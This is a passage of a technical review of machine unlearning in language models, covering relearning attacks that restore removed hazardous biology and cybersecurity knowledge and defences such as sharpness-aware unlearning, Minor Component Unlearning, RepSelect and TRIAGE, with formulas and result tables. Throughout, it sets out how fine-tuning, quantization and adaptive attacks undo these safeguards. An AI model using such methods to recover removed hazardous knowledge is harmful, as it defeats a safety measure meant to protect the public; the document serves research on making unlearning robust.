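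They propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the ways people will actually use the model. In practice, they recommend that testers state an "injection budget", report leakage in several formats, and include tests for memorization. The budget is the least developed of these proposals, since they admit that their own ways of measuring injected information are heuristic.

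The critique doesn't overturn all the evidence of shallow forgetting. Testers can measure how much an attack teaches by running it on a model that was never taught the information, as Deeb and Roger did. Łucki and colleagues restored an RMU model's biology score by removing directions from its activations, without any training text. The variation between formats mainly undermines negative results. If a model can write out a forgotten name in one format and a retrained model can't, failures in other formats don't show that the name is gone. Feng and colleagues accept a similar asymmetry for memorization tests, where a positive result strongly suggests that the information is present and a negative one is inconclusive.

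### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, ask whether a model's internal state can show in advance if forgetting will last. They call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning brings accuracy on the forget set nearly back to its original level, and catastrophic if accuracy on the retain set collapses as well. Ideally, forgetting is irreversible but not catastrophic.

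The experiments tested unlearning of scientific abstracts and computer code in Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. After a single unlearning request, the forgetting was usually reversible and not catastrophic. The table shows the results of 100 successive requests with gradient ascent, followed by relearning on the whole forget set. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

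| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned → relearned | Retain set, unlearned → relearned | Internal distance, unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 → 104.6 |

All three models looked ruined before relearning, but only the last stayed that way. The internal distance separated it from the others in advance. To compute it, Xu and colleagues find the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most at each layer, and plot the average activation as a point p on those directions:

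distance = average over layers of ‖p_now − p_original‖

They add three other measures. One is the angle between the main directions of the activations before and after unlearning. Another, centered kernel alignment, compares two tables, K₁ and K₂, of how similar a layer's activations are for each pair of inputs, after centring:

CKA = Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁²) · Tr(K₂²))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A CKA near 1 means the layer still groups inputs as it did before. Fisher information is the average squared gradient for each weight, and it measures how strongly the weights affect the model's predictions.

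The distance works as a warning sign only within one setup. On a chat version of Llama 3, a gradient ascent model at a distance of 2.56 recovered from 0% to 77.2% on the forget set, while an NPO model at 1.26 recovered from 20.6% to 43.6%. The paper limits its claim to a fixed relearning budget and data source. The distance is also measured from the original model, so it doesn't show whether a model has forgotten the right things or is merely damaged.

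The re-teaching objection also applies to the relearning results. Training on the forget set raised two of the models above their original accuracy, which recovery alone can't explain. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning reinforces useful features, but extra training on the same text is a simpler explanation. They also tested relearning with other data, after 100 unlearning requests at a slightly different learning rate had cut forget-set accuracy to zero.

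| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Unrelated data brought accuracy back to 65.7%, even though it can't have taught the model the forgotten abstracts. It may have restored the model's general language ability, which would help with any abstract, including one that was never in its training data. These comparisons don't include a model retrained without the forget set, so it is unknown how much of the 65.7% reflects memory of that set.

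### What each result supports

If an unlearned model quickly regains facts that the attack didn't supply, and a model retrained without those facts doesn't produce them after the same attack, the unlearned model's weights still held them. Yoon and colleagues' result on TOFU meets both conditions, so it refutes the claim that the method removed the information, at least for the model and settings tested. The amount recovered is a minimum for how much remained, because a better attack might recover more.

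**Fast recovery without controls** is evidence that someone with the same training data and computing power can obtain a model that answers the questions. A company deciding whether to publish its model's weights needs to know this, wherever the answers came from. But if the attacker trained on the answers, the result is not evidence that the company failed to delete someone's data.

In another experiment on Yi-6B, quantization, reworded prompts, a jailbreak and worked examples all left forget-set accuracy at 0.03% or less. Relearning then raised it to 78.2%, so the four failed attacks had given little indication of how well relearning would work.

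Xu and colleagues' best candidate for lasting, targeted forgetting is a version of gradient difference that updates only the most influential weights. It cut forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, but retain-set accuracy also fell by 14 points. A relearning attack with unrelated data raised forget-set accuracy only to 31.5%. They cautiously call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The reported attacks on this method used retain-set or unrelated data, never the forget set, which was their most effective source of data for relearning.

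A small gain may also mean that the model never forgot anything or that it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports both cases among 11 versions of Llama 3.1 unlearned on WMDP. Some had barely changed and so had little to regain, while others recovered little because their general behaviour had collapsed.

Even a good result on a split test supports a claim only about the training data and number of steps used. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Retraining on those two topics brought back little of the rest within 1,000 steps, but other training data might have brought back more.

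## Methods trained to withstand relearning

Once relearning attacks became a common test, researchers began designing unlearning methods to withstand them. Siddiqui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the retain set alone could bring back forgotten images, and proposed regularizing a classifier's weights to resist tampering. Three methods for language models draw on a closer analysis of why fine-tuning restores knowledge so quickly. Their results depend on how long the attack ran, whether anyone adapted it to the defence, and how much general ability the model kept.

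### Sharpness-aware unlearning

In 2025, Fan, Jia and colleagues, in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, showed that one epoch of fine-tuning on 20 to 60 forget-set samples could undo NPO. (The group includes the lead author of the SimNPO paper.) Their remedy treats the attack as a small change δ to the weights w and trains the model against the worst such change:

minimise over w: [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(w + δ) ] + λ · L_retain(w)

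L_forget is an unlearning loss, such as NPO's, that is low when the model has forgotten. The radius ρ limits the size of the change, and λ sets the weight on the retain set. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique for training models whose performance doesn't depend on the exact values of their weights.

Suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 0.1. Moving a distance d away can raise the loss to 0.1 + 50d² for the first set and 0.1 + d² for the second. Within a radius ρ of 0.1, the worst-case losses are 0.60 and 0.11. The second set therefore scores better under SAM, while the two score the same under ordinary unlearning.

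Finding the worst δ exactly would take too long, so SAM uses an approximation:

δ = ρ · ∇L_forget(w) / ‖∇L_forget(w)‖

Each training step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that undoes the forgetting fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights.

Fan and colleagues report that SAM and other smoothing techniques consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE, and helped against jailbreak prompts. Two groups with competing methods later tested SAM combined with NPO against longer attacks, and neither found much benefit.

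In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi fine-tuned for ten epochs and measured the probability the model gave to correct answers about WMDP's biology material. It was 15.6% with SAM, 14.8% with plain NPO and 16.8% for the original model. They ran SAM with settings tuned for plain NPO, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 epochs. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions returned to 57.7% with SAM and 57.1% without it, compared with 57.6% before unlearning. The biology score after the attack was 61.9% with SAM and 66.7% without it, compared with 64.0% for the original model. SAM made little difference to utility. In the cybersecurity runs, MMLU was about 60% with or without it, compared with 65% originally.

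Both groups defeated SAM with their ordinary attacks, without tailoring them to it. Their results are consistent with the original claim, which rested on a much milder attack of one epoch on 60 samples. Training against a step of length ρ may slow an attacker down, but it offers no protection once fine-tuning has moved the weights much further than ρ.

### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao and colleagues proposed their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), in May 2026, after studying which parts of a model's activations an attack restores. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most across the forget set. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounts for the rest. For each component, they measured how much of the change from unlearning the attack reversed:

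recovery = (unlearned − relearned) / (unlearned − original)

Each term is the activation's position along that component. If unlearning moves that position from 5 to 1 and relearning brings it back to 4.8, the recovery is −3.8 / −4 = 0.95.

In Llama 3.1, gradient ascent changed mainly the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along minor components. NPO and RMU showed the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues derive it from a simplified, linear model of training:

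recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−c · σ² · T)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. An attack that reverses 95% of the change along one component would reverse only 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

By the same formula, an attack a hundred times as long would reverse 95% there too. Xiao and colleagues argue that even a very long attack would fail in practice, because minor components mostly reflect details of individual examples and training on other examples gives no consistent signal for restoring them. If they are wrong, MCU only makes relearning take longer.

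MCU subtracts the average direction and the most dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. Xiao and colleagues applied it to RMU, which pushes activations towards a random point, and to MLP Breaking, which works on the outputs of the blocks in each layer that are thought to store many facts. MLP Breaking pushes each output h until it is perpendicular to its original value:

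loss = average of ReLU( (h_now · h_original) / ‖h_original‖² )

Suppose an output is (10, 2), with the dominant component first. Changing the 10 to −0.4 brings the loss to zero without changing the 2. MCU excludes the first number from the loss, so the loss reaches zero only when the second number is zero.

Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's split test as the attack. They unlearned all the facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%. Fine-tuning lasted 100 epochs on WMDP and 30 on dates of historical events. They smoothed the accuracy curve and reported its peak. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack on Llama 3.1, where guessing scores about 25%. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier method by two of RepSelect's authors, removes common directions from each weight update.

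| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

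MCU alone did little, lowering the scores after the attack by one to four points. CIR did most of the work, and MCU added between three and nine points of protection on top of it. On cybersecurity, SAM added more than MCU did, although Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent. (The table omits SAM without CIR because the published figures for cybersecurity and for dates are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error.)

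The WMDP test sets were also small. They contained a fifth of the questions, about 41 of 203 for cybersecurity and 29 of 144 for biology, so a three-point difference on biology could easily be chance. The gain remained when Xiao and colleagues compared versions with nearly equal accuracy before the attack. Adding MCU lowered the score after the attack from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology.

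They chose how many components to remove partly by the score after the attack, which tuned the defence to the test. The number made little difference on cybersecurity. On biology, removing only two gave a score of 36.7%, worse than CIR alone, while removing anywhere from 4 to 32 gave 24% to 27%.

They also adapted an attack to the defence by training the unlearned model's activations to match the original model's. This restored the gradient ascent models completely, but the model with CIR and MCU reached only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. On cybersecurity, the attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning had. The attack requires a copy of the original model, which an attacker could use directly, so it is more a test of the explanation than a realistic threat.

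Models unlearned using MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU kept most of their utility, with MMLU falling from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%. RMU with CIR and MCU did about as well after unlearning the WMDP subjects, but its MMLU score dropped to 57.2% after unlearning the dates. Utility fell further without CIR, and RMU with MCU scored 49.3% on MMLU after unlearning the cybersecurity material. Xiao and colleagues left quantization and jailbreak prompts to future work.

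### RepSelect

RepSelect followed in June 2026 and rests on a similar diagnosis, but it edits the weight update instead of the loss. Sondej and colleagues simulated a short fine-tuning attack on Llama 3.1 and found that 34% of the weight change they analysed in one layer fell in the 50 directions most prominent in the forget set. The unlearning baselines put 33% to 41% of their changes in the same directions, compared with about 6% for RepSelect, so the attacker could easily reverse the baselines' changes.

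RepSelect first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set, so that the model expresses the knowledge or behaviour more strongly. With the adapter active, it adds up the gradient over the forget set without changing the weights. It then uses singular value decomposition to split this total into directions, and shrinks the 512 strongest. Finally, it removes the adapter and updates the model's weights in a single step using the modified gradient.

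The shrinking happens twice, once for the inputs to each weight matrix and once for its outputs. Each time, RepSelect divides a direction's strength by its ratio to λ_min, the weakest of the 512:

new strength = λ / (λ / λ_min)² = λ_min² / λ

Strengths of 100, 10 and 1 become 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The directions that dominated the gradient now contribute least.

Sondej and colleagues stopped unlearning with each method once the KL divergence between the model's predictions on Wikipedia text and the original model's reached 0.01. They then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on paraphrases of half of the WMDP questions, tested it on the other half, and kept the result from the epoch with the most recovery. They set the attack's learning rate so that recovery levelled off within the ten epochs. The table gives the average probability per token of the correct answer, in percent, for 95 biology questions.

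| Attack | Original | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on biology web pages | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuning without the 512 strongest directions | – | – | 2.7 |

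Quantization and benign relearning raised RepSelect's score by at most 0.1 points. The benign test may have been too easy because its web pages look nothing like the short factual statements that RepSelect had unlearned. Yoon and colleagues found that similar sentence structure can matter more than a shared topic in relearning. The attack with other hazardous facts is stricter in this respect because its sentences have the same form as the unlearned ones. This attack nearly doubled the score, though from a very low starting point.

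NPO's row is weak evidence about whether its forgetting lasts, because it had hardly forgotten anything before the attack. The headline claim has a similar weakness. Sondej and colleagues report that, across five datasets and three models, RepSelect lowered the probability of the target answers after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best baseline did, but the ratio can be large simply because the baseline's reduction is close to zero. On animal abuse, one of two harmful behaviours they tried to remove, they report that RepSelect's own reduction after the attack was only 13%. They point out that the effect compounds over a long answer, since 0.87 to the power of 50 is about 0.001.

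The strict limit on drift doesn't fully explain the baselines' weakness. When Sondej and colleagues loosened it thirtyfold, every baseline still scored above 11% after the attack, while RepSelect fell to 0.5%. But RepSelect's MMLU score also fell, from 71.3% to 49.4%, while the baselines' scores barely moved, so methods with equal drift on Wikipedia text did different amounts of damage. At the standard limit, RepSelect lost only 0.2 points in the main measurement and continued ordinary biology passages about as well as the original model, with a ROUGE score of 30.8 compared with 31.3.

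Sondej and colleagues tuned every method, including the baselines, over 30 trials to get the lowest score after the fine-tuning attack, and averaged the ten best. This gives the baselines a fair chance, but the score they report is also the one they used to choose the trials. Using the median trial instead made the baselines look worse, and RepSelect kept most of its lead.

They also designed two attacks specifically against RepSelect. One filters the attacker's own updates the way RepSelect does, and the other, in the last row of the table, removes the strongest directions entirely. Both recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues conclude that knowing the defence gives an attacker no advantage, and they invite others to try different adaptive attacks. Their conclusion is too broad, because both attacks restrict the attacker to the weaker directions, while ordinary fine-tuning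 can use all of them.

### A damaged model also recovers little

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that models regain little from a relearning attack if they never forgot the material or are too damaged to answer. In September 2026, Ataee and Triantafillou distinguished the two cases by measuring internal change in the models. They attacked 11 versions of Llama 3.1, each unlearned on WMDP with a different method. Each attack trained the model for five epochs, or about 65 steps, on 50 forget-set documents.

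TRIAGE compares F, each model's Fisher information (the average squared gradient for each weight) on a given body of text, before and after unlearning:

shift = 100 × ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

With only two weights, a change from (4, 3) to (4, 2.6) is a shift of 0.4 / 5, or 8%. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate the shift separately on hazardous text, on harmless text about related subjects, and on Wikipedia text. A large shift on Wikipedia text indicates general damage.

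| Condition after unlearning | Methods | Shift on hazardous text | Shift on Wikipedia text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changed | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.03–0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.002 to 0.006 |
| Changed mainly around the subject | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 0.059 to 0.302 |
| Damaged in general | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0.000 to 0.012 |

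Ranking the models by accuracy regained would put the three ruined models alongside the three that had unlearned nothing, with all six ahead of RMU. The gradient ascent model regained almost no accuracy because unlearning had raised its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text roughly a thousandfold.

RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, nearly everything it had lost. Unlearning had cut its accuracy by 48% in relative terms, compared with 55% for gradient ascent, which ended at chance. Based on these figures, the original accuracy was about 56%, and RMU lost about 27 points.

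Across the 11 models, those that changed more internally on hazardous text tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.03), so a large internal change is not a sign of lasting removal. Part of the correlation is trivial, because models that never forgot have no shift and nothing to regain. Ataee and Triantafillou also tried only one strength of attack, so their results compare the models under a mild attack but don't measure how far each could recover.

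Both RepSelect and MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU kept MMLU scores close to the original, so they did not cause this kind of general collapse. They could still have damaged knowledge of subjects near the forgotten one, as RMU did in the WMDP++ tests despite a good MMLU score. RepSelect's biology passages partly test for this, but continuing a passage is easier than answering specialist questions about it.

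### Filtering and distillation

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. RepSelect's biology attack used 282 short paraphrases for ten epochs. Even at 95 tokens each, that is under 270,000 tokens, less than a thousandth as many. MCU's 100 epochs also covered only a few hundred sentences. Neither result shows how these methods would fare against an attack as long as the one on the filtered models.

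Filtering doesn't help a developer whose model has already learned the material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a method for this case. The developer first applies unlearning to the model, then trains a new, randomly initialized model to imitate its outputs. Ordinary unlearning starts from the old weights, so hidden connections can survive in them. For example, the unlearned model might still connect Marta Velin with Kotor internally but never reveal it. The new model learns only from the outputs, so it imitates this behavior without inheriting the connection.

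Distillation can make shallow forgetting more durable, provided that the first model's outputs don't leak the answers. Sondej and colleagues accept that it works but say it takes compute on the order of pretraining, while a RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes on a single processor. They present RepSelect as evidence that developers can get robust forgetting without that much compute. The evidence would be stronger if a model trained on filtered data had been put through the same ten epochs. Nobody knows what probability a model that had never seen the hazardous facts would then give to the correct answers, so RepSelect's 3.8% could be close to that figure or well above it.
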